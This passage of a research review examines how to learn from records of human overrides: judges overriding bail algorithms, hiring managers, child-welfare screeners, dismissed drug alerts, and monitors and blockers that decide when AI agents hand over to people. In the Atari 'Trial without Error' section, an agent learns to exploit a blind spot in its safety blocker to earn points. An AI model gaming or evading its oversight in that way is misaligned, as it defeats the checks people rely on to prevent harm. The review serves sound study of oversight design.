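Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail decisions in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, where judges decide whether a defendant goes free before trial. By law, they may consider only the risk that the defendant will fail to appear in court or be arrested again. An algorithm scores that risk and recommends release or detention, which the judge can override. In 37,855 cases, 62 judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

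A judge who releases fewer people will tend to see less misconduct, regardless of skill. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct would have followed from releasing the 80% with the lowest risk scores. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done, so they estimated it from differences between strict and lenient judges, which they could do because the court assigned cases almost at random.

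By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, the judges' decisions led to a misconduct rate 2.4 percentage points higher than the algorithm's would have. An estimated 69% of the judges would have done better by releasing people at random, though this estimate is imprecise (standard error of 14 points). The main result changed little when the researchers counted only some types of misconduct or weighted each type by its cost to society.

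The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, so a count of overrides would not have identified them. The difference seems to lie in how judges used information the algorithm lacked, some of which was irrelevant. For example, after hearing a case in which an unrelated defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over their next four shifts, while the stronger judges' rate did not detectably change.

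Angelova and colleagues also trained two models to predict judges' decisions from the information the algorithm used, one for the stronger judges and one for the weaker. This is close to training on an intervention record. If the court had followed either model's predictions, the misconduct rate would have been slightly higher than the algorithm's, with almost no difference between the two models. The stronger judges did better than their model, and the weaker judges did worse than theirs. The weaker judges' misconduct rate was 3.5 percentage points above the algorithm's, and the pattern their model could learn accounted for only about 0.7 of those points.

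These estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that imitation can improve on poor reviewers, because a model leaves out the erratic part of their decisions. Imitation can also lose what good reviewers add, if they rely on information the model never sees. A model trained on Anthropic's testers would not improve on them in this way, because their usual response was the mistake, and smoothing out their differences would preserve it.

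Overrides can also reflect the consequences a reviewer expects for disagreeing. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), a later paper by the same three economists, found that judges facing a competitive election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates hardly changed. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. A recommendation to be lenient raised the number of lenient decisions in marginal cases by 30–40%. These results fit the idea that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge. A judge who releases someone against advice may expect to be blamed if it goes wrong, and a model trained on that judge's decisions would learn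 the fear of blame along with the judge's view of the risk.

Evidence on hiring managers is similar. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whom they liked. The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired an applicant over a higher-rated one who went unhired. On average, the 445 managers made 22% of the exceptions they could have made.

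The firms cared a great deal about how long people stayed, because new workers spent their first weeks in paid training and half left within about three months. Introducing the test lengthened the average stay by about a quarter. Managers who made exceptions one standard deviation more often than average hired people whose stays were 6–7% shorter, even compared with managers at the same location who had similar applicants.

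A high exception rate might mean that a manager's green applicants were unusually weak. Hoffman and colleagues checked this by looking at applicants whom a manager passed over but who were hired there in a later month. Greens passed over for a red stayed about 14% longer than the red did. For greens passed over for a yellow, the difference was only about 4% and too noisy to be sure of. They also found no sign that managers who made more exceptions got more productive workers in exchange for shorter stays.

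The data do not include job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned the job down looks the same as a manager who ignored the test. The managers usually did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. Hoffman and colleagues think a manager's own judgment may be worth more in skilled work.

### Screeners who noticed wrong scores

The best evidence in favour of human overrides comes from a software fault. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child-welfare hotline workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, software showed them a risk score from 1 to 20 for most calls. Some of the scores were wrong because the software misread some of its inputs, often as zero. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and examined the workers' decisions,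 using 11,802 calls from before and after the software arrived.

The workers had often resisted the wrong scores. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they chose to investigate almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, but only about 30% of the others in that range. At the top of the scale, the software marked calls for mandatory investigation, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to turn one away. Even there, they were less likely to investigate calls marked by mistake, investigating 57% of them compared with 66% of all marked calls.

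Later events suggest they had good reason. When social workers visited the families in the 11–15 group, they accepted more than half of the underestimated cases for services, compared with 15% of the others. The workers were less successful with scores that were too high. Except at the top of the scale, they investigated overestimated cases about as often as correctly scored ones.

De-Arteaga and colleagues offer some reasons for the workers' success. The workers heard the call itself and could look up the original records, including the ones the software had misread. They had also learned the job before the score existed. It is unclear whether people hired afterwards would do as well, which matters for any organisation that expects its reviewers to keep skills they no longer practise.

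The studies of hotline workers and judges measured different things. De-Arteaga and colleagues asked whether people notice when software is broken, and judged their decisions against the score the same software would have given with correct inputs. Angelova and colleagues asked whether overrides improve on software that works as intended, and judged them by what defendants went on to do. Someone could be good at noticing broken software and still make worse decisions when overriding software that works. The hotline workers turned away about a third of the calls marked for mandatory investigation, most of which the software had probably marked correctly. They may have had good reasons, since the score covered only part of what they had to consider, but the study doesn't establish that.

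The judges also had less information than the hotline workers. They generally decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted under five minutes, usually without questioning the defendant, whereas a hotline worker who has just spoken to a caller knows things that no score contains. The same worker's overrides may therefore be very valuable as training data while the software is faulty and much less valuable after it is repaired, but an ordinary record does not show which scores were faulty at the time.

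### Dismissed drug warnings

Drug-safety alerts are a harder case because overrides are common and difficult to interpret. When a doctor enters a prescription, hospital software may warn of a drug interaction, an unusual dose or a patient's allergy. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* reports that doctors dismiss between 49% and 96% of these warnings.

Many of these overrides are sensible. According to *Designing and evaluating contextualized drug–drug interaction algorithms*, clinicians override up to 90% of interaction alerts, mainly because they don't consider them relevant. For example, a patient may have taken the drug before and tolerated it well. If most alerts are irrelevant, clinicians with good judgment would override most of them.

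A doctor who has dismissed many pointless warnings may stop reading them, and the log entry is the same whether the doctor considered a warning and rejected it or dismissed it unread. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a 2020 systematic review by Poly, Islam and others, concludes that too many alerts lead doctors to override relevant ones too. It cites a study of overridden drug interaction alerts that counted 22 serious adverse drug events in three months.

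Some of the same researchers have trained models on such entries. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning Approach to Reduce Alert Fatigue*, used 6,453 prescriptions that had set off an alert at a teaching hospital in Taiwan. Their best model used inputs such as the drug, the diagnosis, the department and the doctor's identity to predict whether the doctor would accept or reject the alert. Given one accepted and one rejected alert, it would tell which was which about 94% of the time. The researchers propose that hospital software use such a model to withhold the alerts a doctor would probably reject, or show them less prominently. The doctor would still get a weekly email report of everything.

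A score of 94% shows that doctors' responses follow regular patterns, but those patterns could come from habit as well as judgment. A doctor who carefully rejects every irrelevant warning about one drug is easy to predict. So is a doctor who rejects every warning, whom the model can recognise from the identity code alone. Withholding alerts from the first doctor would save time at little risk. Withholding them from the second would remove the few warnings that the doctor might still have noticed, and the weekly email could arrive after the patient had taken the drug. Poly and colleagues count it as a strength that the model adapts to each physician, but whether it is one depends on the physician. This can't be determined from the training labels, which record only the doctor's response and not whether it was right.

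Outside review can help show which overrides were justified. *The Overriding of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Drug Safety Alerts* covers 11,350 of the most serious alerts at a hospital in Jeddah, all of which a physician or pharmacist had overridden. Researchers used patients' records to judge how staff had handled the alerts, and found that staff were more likely to have responded appropriately to allergy alerts than to other kinds. A developer with such a review could give more weight to the types of override that usually proved justified.

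Another method is to plant cases whose right answer is known, as Anthropic did. If a hospital knew how often each doctor heeded warnings that mattered, it could estimate how useful that doctor's dismissals were as training data. But it could hardly insert false prescriptions into real patients' care. De-Arteaga and colleagues make a similar point about child welfare, where it would be unethical to show workers wrong scores on purpose. Hospitals would have to use simulated patients, and the doctors, like Anthropic's testers, would have nothing at stake in their decisions.

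## The outcomes that intervention records leave out

An ordinary intervention record shows what happened after the reviewer's decision, but not what would have happened after the opposite one. Unlike a test with simulated patients, it doesn't contain the right answer to each case. A learner may therefore be unable to tell which interventions helped, so the second premise, that records hold enough to show why reviewers intervened, can fail even if the reviewers are excellent.

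Suppose a log contains 100 cases in which a user overrode an agent, and nothing bad followed in any of them. Count each failure as one unit of harm and each override as 0.2 units, for the user's time and the delay. If 90 of the 100 overridden actions would have failed, the overrides prevented 90 units of harm and caused 20, a net gain of 0.7 per case. If only 10 would have failed, the overrides prevented 10 units and caused 20, a net loss of 0.1 per case. The log is the same in both situations, and even a million more entries of the same kind would not show which one is true.

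### The value of intervention and the risk of failure

Write Q for the expected outcome of a choice, costs included. The value of intervention is then

Q(intervene) − Q(continue)

If all errors are equally bad and the human's answer is final, this reduces to a − q − c from the learning-to-defer rule. In the example above, Q(intervene) is −0.2, and Q(continue) is either −0.9 or −0.1. A log of overrides contains evidence about Q(intervene) but none about Q(continue).

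Developers often build monitors that estimate the probability that the agent will fail if it continues, which concerns only Q(continue). *Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes two situations in which a monitor estimates the same risk of failure, 0.82. In the first, a more capable system could take over and rescue the task. In the second, the task would fail no matter who took over, so it is best to quit. A rule based only on the risk would choose the same action in both situations.

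Coding agents present the same problem. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) distinguishes three reasons an agent might fail. The issue may be too hard for almost any model, in which case the agent should stop or ask a human. The model may be too weak, so a stronger one should take over. Or the attempt may have gone wrong by chance, and the same model could succeed if it starts again.

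Shi and Assunção tested failure monitors that read an agent's work partway through, using 3,492 attempts by seven models at 500 issues. Given one failed and one successful attempt, a monitor identified the failure about 62% of the time. A score that ignored the attempt and only counted how many other models had failed the same issue did so 92% of the time. Once the researchers accounted for the difficulty of the issue and the general ability of the model, the monitors did not measurably improve the prediction. An alarm therefore indicated a hard issue or a weak model, and gave almost no sign of whether a second attempt would help. These monitors were fairly simple and better ones may do more, but anyone who trains a monitor on failures should expect it to learn first which tasks are hard.

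Intervening can also ruin work that was going well. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) ran agents with and without an automated critic. When the critic predicted failure, it either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. Its predictions were accurate, rating a failed attempt as more likely to fail than a successful one 94% of the time. But on a set of multi-step questions, its interventions cut one model's success rate from 64% to about 38% and barely changed another's.

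A short calculation explains how this can happen. Let p be the share of tasks that the agent fails alone, r the share of those failures that intervention rescues, and d the share of successes that it ruins. Intervention changes the success rate by

p · r − (1 − p) · d

Intervention raises the success rate only if the agent's failure rate, p, is greater than d / (r + d), where r is the share of failures that intervention rescues and d is the share of successes it ruins. In a trial of 50 simulated household tasks, one agent failed 89% of the time, and intervention rescued about 12% of the failures and ruined about 56% of the successes. The threshold is 0.56 / 0.68, or 82%, so the agent failed often enough for intervention to help. In the full test of 202 tasks, the best reported setting raised the success rate by a statistically significant 2.8 percentage points. The estimate of d is fragile,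 though, because the agent had only five or six successes in the trial. Estimating r and d also requires running the same tasks with and without intervention, and an ordinary log contains each task only once.

### Trying every option from the same point

Zhang and colleagues obtained the missing outcomes by replaying agents' attempts at tasks. They worked mainly in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, with two small language models as agents. They recorded an agent's attempt, chose a point in it, and replayed the agent to that point, discarding the replay if any step differed from the original. From there, they tried letting the agent continue, having a planning program built into the simulation take over in place of a human expert, and ending the attempt immediately.

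A success scored 1 and a failure scored −1, with 0.01 subtracted for each step and 0.05 for calling in the planner. Quitting scored 0. The researchers measured each monitoring system by its regret, the average gap between the score of the option it chose and the score of the best option at that point.

Most of the systems they compared differed in several ways at once, so they also ran a controlled test. They kept the inputs, the learning method and the way of setting thresholds the same, and changed only what the system learned to predict. They repeated this in 26 runs, and again in a second set of eight runs with decision points spread more evenly through each task:

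| What the system learned to predict | Regret, main runs | Regret, evenly spread points |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent would fail if it continued | 0.513 | 0.295 |
| The agent's score if it continued | 0.451 | 0.245 |
| Whether the planner would succeed | 0.124 | 0.081 |
| The planner's score minus the agent's | 0.152 | 0.148 |
| The planner's score if it took over | 0.094 | 0.098 |
| Both scores, predicted separately | 0.069 | 0.095 |

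Predicting the outcome of intervening, rather than failure, cut regret from 0.51 to 0.09. A more precise measure of how badly the agent would do (second row) helped much less. The inputs were the same throughout, so the system that predicted failure had the information needed for good decisions but was not trained to use it.

The difference between the two scores is the value of intervention, but it did worse than the planner's score alone because the systems could also quit. Quitting is best when both scores are below zero, and the difference doesn't show whether they are. The planner's score worked well on its own because this planner could complete almost any task that was still possible, so if it was likely to fail, the agent was too.

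Human reviewers are seldom that capable, so the tests with a weaker planner are more informative about them. When the planner made random mistakes, predicting its results still worked much better than predicting the agent's failure. When the planner stopped after only two or three steps, predicting its score gave a regret of 0.32 or 0.43, worse than the 0.23 or 0.35 from predicting failure. Only predicting both scores separately still beat predicting failure, with a regret of 0.11 or 0.21. Some participants in Guo and colleagues' web study also made brief corrections and handed control back. For reviewers like them, a developer would probably need outcomes for both options, but an ordinary record contains at most one.

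Each option ran only once from each point, so chance could have affected which one looked best. When Zhang and colleagues repeated two of the options five times from 72 of the points, the best option changed in only 4.2% of cases.

### Why recalibrating a risk score doesn't help

Recalibrating a poor monitor can make its probabilities more accurate, but if the rule is to intervene whenever the score exceeds a threshold, it usually doesn't change which groups of cases a threshold can pick out. This is because recalibration usually applies an increasing function to the scores, which keeps the cases in the same order. Scores of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, for example, might become 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. If a case that a human could rescue has a score of 0.8, and two hopeless cases have scores of 0.7 and 0.9, no threshold separates the first from the other two, before or after such a recalibration.

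Zhang and colleagues found that among points where the predicted risk of failure was above 0.7, intervening was best in 46% and quitting in 48%, with the two kinds mixed along the whole range. They also recalibrated the agents' own confidence ratings with Platt scaling, which fits a smooth increasing curve. This cut the average calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but left regret at 0.318, even though they chose new thresholds. Isotonic regression, which can give neighbouring cases the same score, raised regret from 0.358 to 0.462 when applied to the predicted risk of failure, possibly because cases with the same score can no longer be separated.

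Calibration still matters when a system weighs its probabilities against a penalty for asking, but an accurate estimate of the risk of failure does not measure how much a human would help.

### The online test and the smaller gains

In the replay experiments, each system made one decision at a fixed point. Zhang and colleagues also tested systems that decided after every step of 300 new household tasks, so each decision affected what came next. A stronger language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, replaced the planner and finished any task handed to it.

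| Policy | Tasks handed over | Tasks completed | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent always continues | 0% | 24% | −0.719 |
| Always hand over | 100% | 40% | −0.391 |
| Hand over according to risk of failure | 48% | 37% | −0.146 |
| System trained on the outcomes of each option | 35% | 45% | 0.020 |
| Quit after one step | 0% | 0% | −0.010 |

The system trained on outcomes completed more tasks with fewer handovers, and it scored higher than the risk-based system in all six runs. However, its average score was only 0.03 higher than the score for quitting after one step, and Zhang and colleagues give no margin of error for that gap. They also could not tell how much of the improvement over the risk-based system came from better handovers and how much from giving up at the right time.

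Gains were smaller outside ALFWorld. In ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments, training on outcomes cut regret from 0.245 to 0.169. On GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, regret fell from 0.423 to 0.394. On HotpotQA, a set of multi-step questions, it fell from 0.436 to 0.417, which could be chance. In the last two tests, intervening only meant having the same model check its own answer, which may not have helped much.

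To find out, the researchers replaced the check with one that always gave the right answer. The advantage over the risk-based system grew from 0.028 to 0.127 on the maths problems but only from 0.043 to 0.052 on the questions. The original advantage in maths was probably small because the check was weak, whereas on the questions the risk of failure may already have been a good enough guide. If the helper is always right, as the escalation model of DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju assumes, a system only needs to know the risk of failure. That risk becomes a worse guide as the helper becomes less reliable.

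Replaying a task with a human reviewer would be harder. A person who has seen one branch remembers it in the next, and a person who knows that nothing is at stake may pay less attention, as Anthropic's testers perhaps did. The method also takes longer. In ALFWorld, running both the agent and the planner from each point took about twice as long as running the agent alone. But a developer may not need every branch. In a separate test with four options, running only a quarter of the extra branches, chosen where the system's predictions were most uncertain, kept 92% of the improvement.

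### Selective labels

If replay is impossible, developers have to use whatever outcomes the record contains, and the reviewer's decisions determine which ones those are. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, studied it with data from the Allegheny County child-welfare hotline. They wanted to predict whether a child would be placed outside the home within two years, but they knew this outcome only for the cases that hotline workers had chosen to investigate.

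Let X be the recorded facts of a case, Y the outcome, and D = 1 when a human makes the decision that makes the outcome visible. The developer wants P(Y | X), the probability of the outcome given the facts. But a model trained on the visible outcomes learns P(Y | X, D = 1), the probability given both the facts and that decision.

For a coding agent, D = 1 means the user let the command run. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 branch deletions, of which 100 would destroy something somebody needs. An attentive user refuses 90 of those 100 and approves everything else. Then 910 deletions run and 10 do damage, a rate of 1.1%. A model trained on these outcomes would learn that deletions are quite safe, because the record shows less damage when the reviewer catches more of the harmful actions. If the agent then stopped asking for approval, 10% of its deletions would do damage.

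Reweighting the visible outcomes, so that each stands in for similar ones that are missing, can sometimes correct for this. It requires overlap, also called positivity, which means that every type of case has some chance of getting either decision. If users refuse every deletion of a certain type, there is no outcome to reweight. De-Arteaga and her co-authors point out that overlap is likely to be missing where the right decision is obvious or a rule dictates it. Some defendants in New Hampshire, for example, are not eligible for bail, so there is no record of what they would do if released.

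Their remedy is to trust the experts' decisions where the experts agree. Every case has a human decision, so they first train a model to predict it. If the model gives a type of call less than a 5% chance of being investigated, they treat those calls as if they had turned out to be harmless. For the rest, they use real outcomes. With real hotline data, this made little difference to overall accuracy, because few calls were that clear-cut. It helped a great deal in a partly simulated version, where the researchers had made the workers right about the calls they turned away.

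In most records, only one person decides each case, so apparent agreement may reflect a single reviewer's habits. In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) deal with this by estimating how much each prediction would change if one expert's past decisions counted slightly more. If a prediction depends on only one or two experts, they do not count it as agreement. This would help with a log in which most refusals come from one cautious user.

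The 2021 paper also uses agreement to correct for outcomes that measure the wrong thing. A hotline worker may rightly send someone to visit a family that needs help, even if the child is never removed from the home. A model trained only on removals would treat that visit as a mistake. Likewise, an agent may have lacked permission for a deletion even if it destroyed nothing, and a user's refusal might be the only sign of that in the log.

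Both methods assume that experts who agree are right, and the 2021 paper acknowledges that the data alone cannot confirm this. Experts can share a false belief or a bias. After 50 prompts, Anthropic's testers approved about 95% of the dangerous commands. With a 5% cut-off, that approval rate could be mistaken for expert agreement that the commands were safe.

### What the reviewer saw and the log lacks

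Like the hotline workers, reviewers often act on information that nobody recorded. If that information also affects the outcome, it is a hidden confounder, and comparing recorded outcomes can mislead no matter how many records there are.

*Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning* (Gao and Yin, 2023) shows how with a small example. The paper measures harm, but this report reverses the signs so that higher numbers are better. Suppose a group of cases look identical in the log but are of two equally common kinds. In the first kind, acting brings a benefit of 2 and holding back brings 0. In the second, acting brings 0 and holding back brings 1. The human can partly tell them apart, and acts in 80% of the first kind and 20% of the second.

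The human's average benefit is 1.2. Always acting would bring an average of 1, because acting would bring 2 in half the cases and nothing in the other half. But in 80% of the recorded cases in which the human acted, acting brought 2, so the average benefit in those cases is 1.6. This average is higher than 1 because of the human's judgment about when to act. A learner that compared 1.6 with 1.2 would replace the human with a rule to always act, and the average benefit would fall from 1.2 to 1.

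More data can't correct the estimate exactly, because the log doesn't contain the hidden information, but we can calculate how wrong the estimate might be. Gao and Yin use a number Γ (gamma) to limit how far hidden information could shift the odds of a decision. Γ = 1 means the hidden information has no influence. In the example, the human acts in half of all logged cases, so the odds are 1 to 1. For cases of the first kind, the true odds are 4 to 1, so Γ is 4. With that limit, always acting has an average benefit of 1 under the least favourable mix of cases consistent with the log. This is below the human's 1.2, so the method correctly leaves these cases to the human.

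The human's average of 1.2 needs no correction, because it comes directly from cases the human decided. Only the estimate of what the system would achieve alone is uncertain, which is why hidden information favours deferring under this method. If a developer sets Γ very high, acting alone looks bad in almost every case, and the system may defer unnecessarily.

No one can work out the true Γ from the log alone. Gao and Yin suggest leaving out a recorded fact and using the change in the predicted odds of a decision as a guide, which is reasonable only if the unrecorded facts matter about as much as the recorded ones. In their simulations, the method worked best when Γ was close to the true value, and in one of them it gave no improvement when Γ was far too low. In tests based on loan and stroke data, too high a value reduced the benefit but did not remove it. The researchers knew how strong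 the hidden information was in those tests because they had simulated it, but a company with a log of refused commands would not know this.

In *Quantifying Ignorance in Individual-Level Causal-Effect Estimates under Hidden Confounding*, Jesson, Mindermann and colleagues (2021) combine this kind of limit with two other sources of doubt. Their method estimates a range for the effect of a decision on each individual. The range widens if hidden information could matter, if the data contain few similar cases, or if similar cases all received the same decision. They propose deferring when the range is too wide to support a recommendation. A coding agent that followed this advice would ask before a type of deletion that users had always refused, because the log would hold no outcomes for it, and before a type that users had always approved, because the log would not show what happens after a refusal.

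### Measuring the effect of deferring

A developer whose system already defers some cases to a human can try to measure whether deferring helps. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) describes two situations. In the easier one, the developer knows what the model would have answered on the deferred cases, so the effect of deferring is the human's accuracy on those cases minus the model's.

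They applied this to seven learning-to-defer methods and five datasets. On a hate speech dataset, the best method deferred the tenth of cases where it predicted humans would have the greatest advantage. Humans were 29.5 percentage points more accurate than the model on those cases, but the team's overall accuracy rose by only about 3 points because the model still handled the rest. On a dataset of galaxy images, people were less accurate than the model when they handled more than 30% of the images, and when they handled 10% or 20% the difference could have been due to chance. Averages can also hide differences between groups. On one set of chest X-rays, deferring clearly improved accuracy for men, by as much as 26 points, but the gain for women was smaller and could have been due to chance.

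When a coding agent asks "May I delete these branches?", the developer can tell what the model would have done if it hadn't asked. But the comparison also requires the right answer for every deferred case. Palomba and colleagues had those answers because they used labelled test data, whereas the log of a command that a user refused doesn't show whether the refusal was correct.

In the harder situation, the records also lack the model's answers on deferred cases. If the system defers whenever a score passes a fixed cut-off, the developer can compare cases just above the cut-off with cases just below it. Suppose an agent asks the user about commands with an estimated risk of 30% or more. Commands at 29% and 31% should be much alike, except that the agent asked only about those at 31%. If users lose less time on the commands at 31%, including the time spent answering, asking probably helped.

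Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. It assumes that nothing else relevant changes abruptly at the cut-off. Data can contradict that assumption but never fully confirm it. The result applies only near the cut-off, so it would not show whether asking helps at a risk of 90%. In Palomba and colleagues' tests on real data, many estimates were too uncertain to show an effect in either direction. The design also cannot measure the value of interruptions that users initiate, because no cut-off determines when they happen.

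### Choosing at random when to ask

The most direct way to fill the gap is to choose at random whether an agent asks before running a given type of command. The commands it asks about and those it runs without asking will then be alike on average, including in ways that nobody recorded, so the difference in their average outcomes is the value of intervention for that type of command. The developer doesn't have to assume that experts who agree are right, or guess how much hidden information matters.

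In the branch example from the first section, asking a user who spots half the mistakes saves 8 minutes per deletion. The developer could measure that saving with the experiment without knowing how often users spot mistakes. With 500 commands in each group, the margin of error would be about 6 minutes either way. If only one deletion in 1,000 caused damage, the developer would need roughly a hundred times as many commands to get similar relative precision on the benefit of catching mistakes.

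In such an experiment, running 500 of these deletions without asking would take about 67 more hours of users' time than asking about all of them. That might be acceptable for a few lost branches that somebody can restore, but not for a production database or a patient's prescription. For those, developers could run a refused action in an isolated copy of the system. This would show which files a deletion removes, but not whether a colleague would have needed them the next week. Developers can also label cases in hindsight, as researchers have done with coding agents, but the labelers must still guess what would have happened under the option nobody chose. Reliable estimates of the value of intervention are therefore easiest to get for actions where a mistake does little harm, and a model that learned from those would have to extrapolate to the actions where deferring matters most.

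## What robots and game-playing agents learn from human takeovers

Robotics researchers have long trained machines on human takeovers. A person watches a robot arm or a car, takes the controls when something looks wrong, and later hands them back. The log doesn't record why the person took over, so every training method relies on an assumption about why people step in. If that assumption is false, the machine can learn the wrong lesson even from a very large log.

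A robot can learn from human takeovers to act better, either by copying the correction or by avoiding what it did just before the takeover. It can also learn when to ask a human for help. Only learning when to ask counts as learning to defer, but most of the experiments measured how well the robot acted.

### A blocker trained on four hours of oversight

In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues had a person watch an agent learn to play Atari games for about four hours and block any action that would cause a catastrophe. They then trained a neural network, the blocker, to predict from the screen and the agent's proposed action whether the person would block that action. The blocker replaced the person for the rest of training. The researchers set its threshold to miss as few catastrophes as possible, even if it also blocked some harmless actions.

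Nothing in an Atari game is really catastrophic, so they chose an outcome in each game to count as one:

| Game | Catastrophe | Result with the blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | Shooting the agent's own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | Deaths fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame |

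Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The Pong blocker also stopped every catastrophe when the researchers applied it to other agents, including one they had trained to seek out catastrophes.

In Road Runner, an agent can earn extra points by dying at the right moment and replaying part of the first level. An early version of the blocker prevented the usual form of this trick. After 16 million frames, the agent learned to wait to be killed in the top right corner, where the blocker apparently failed to detect the danger. Its death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight. The researchers then looked through the 20,000 frames of training data and spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels, which they could do because it was clear in the game which actions were fatal. The retrained blocker cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

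The blocker is trained as if the person blocks every catastrophic action and nothing else. This was nearly true, because the overseers were two of the paper's authors and had decided in advance which actions counted as catastrophic. The experiments were also limited to catastrophes that someone could prevent at the last moment, so the overseers needed no skill at the game. Under these conditions, copying the human comes close to learning the value of intervention.

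Saunders and colleagues did not expect the method to scale. They estimated the human time it needs as

C = t · ρ · N

where t is the time a person takes to judge one observation, ρ is the number of observations per catastrophe, and N is the number of catastrophes the blocker must see. In Pong, 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 comes to about four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, ρ rose to about 100,000, and at that rate, collecting the same 120 examples would take 110 days. The better an agent already is, the longer someone has to watch it to collect enough mistakes.

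A blocker trained on too little data tends to block too much. In *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019) trained blockers in a small grid world where the agent had to avoid water. After 500 steps of oversight, a blocker trained the same way as the Atari one caught 98% of the actions a human would block, but only 53% of its blocks were correct. After 2,000 steps, it caught all of them, and 78% of its blocks were correct.

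Good test scores also did not guarantee safety. After 1,000 steps, this blocker caught 96% of bad actions in the test data, yet an agent training under it still caused 157 catastrophes, compared with 188 for an agent without a blocker. The agent may have reached situations that the test data did not cover. A second blocker, trained on data from an agent that planned ahead, reduced that agent's catastrophes from 100 to 22.

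### Silence as approval

The Atari blocker learned from a label on each action. In *Expert Intervention Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) also used the timing of takeovers. They assume that the person considers some range of behaviour good enough. While the robot stays within that range, the person does nothing, even if they would have acted differently, so non-intervention counts as approval. As soon as the robot leaves the range, the person takes over and brings it back.

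Their method learns a function Q(s, a), the cost of taking action a in situation s, and the robot picks the action with the lowest cost. The log constrains Q in three ways, where B is a fixed threshold:

- Q(s, a) ≤ B for the robot's actions while the person let it continue
- Q(s, a) > B for the robot's actions just before a takeover
- Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) for the person's actions during a takeover, where a′ is any other action

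Training penalises each violation in proportion to its size. For example, the penalty for violating the first constraint is max(0, Q(s, a) − B). After each round of driving, the researchers add the new data to the old, refit Q and let the improved robot drive.

They tested the method on a one-tenth-scale car, treating the last 15 steps before each takeover, about three metres of driving, as bad. After 311 steps of human control, the car learned to take a sharp right turn without collisions. HG-DAgger, an older method that learns only from what people do during takeovers, needed 223 steps, but its final steering was about 60% jerkier. Takeovers consist largely of abrupt recoveries, so a robot that learns only from them gets few examples of smooth driving, which here came from the periods when nobody intervened.

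These results measure how well the car drove. In principle, a robot could ask for help whenever every available action had a cost above B, but the experiments did not test this.

### Discounting the moments before a takeover

Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, built a system called Sirius that also treats the moments before a takeover as poor, but it ignores them instead of learning to avoid them. Sirius imitates the actions in its log and gives each one a weight according to its type c:

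w = P\*(c) / P(c)

P(c) is that type's share of the log, and P\*(c) is the share the researchers want it to have in training. They set P\* to one half for human takeovers and to zero for the 15 robot actions before each takeover. Suppose takeovers make up 10% of a log, the actions before them 5%, full human demonstrations 20%, and other robot actions 65%. Takeovers then get a weight of 5, the actions before them get 0, and demonstrations keep a weight of 1. Other robot actions get 0.30 / 0.65, or about 0.46, so that the training shares add up to 1.

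Sirius raised success rates by 8% in simulation and 27% on real robots over the best earlier methods, and its operators had to take over less as training went on. The researchers chose a window of 15 actions because their operator took about two seconds to react. Only one person supervised each task, so the right window for other people could be quite different.

When an operator steps in for no good reason, Sirius ignores two seconds of good data, while expert intervention learning records good actions as bad. If the operator steps in late, both methods can treat the original mistake as acceptable, because it happened before the window they ignore or penalise.

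Researchers are still trying different ways to label the seconds before a takeover. *ValueFormer* (2026), which trains a failure detector partly on takeovers, dates each failure to 1.5 seconds before the human took control and excludes the 3.5 seconds before that as ambiguous. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) uses the second before each takeover to train a driving model to describe the danger in words.

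*FailPoint-X* (2026) has annotators mark an interval of 10 to 40 frames instead of using a fixed delay. The interval starts when the failure may have begun and ends when it has certainly occurred. People then took over from points within these intervals and succeeded in 88.8% of attempts. The robot is known to have failed after the same points, which is information an ordinary takeover log lacks. But the points all come from failed runs, so they can't show how often a takeover would spoil a run that was going well.

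### Takeovers as predictions of failure

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, model the person's decision explicitly. They point out that a supervisor usually has to decide before seeing what the robot will do next, and so must rely on a prediction. In their model, the probability that the person takes over is

Φ(Q(s, a\_human) − E[Q(s, a\_robot)] − c)

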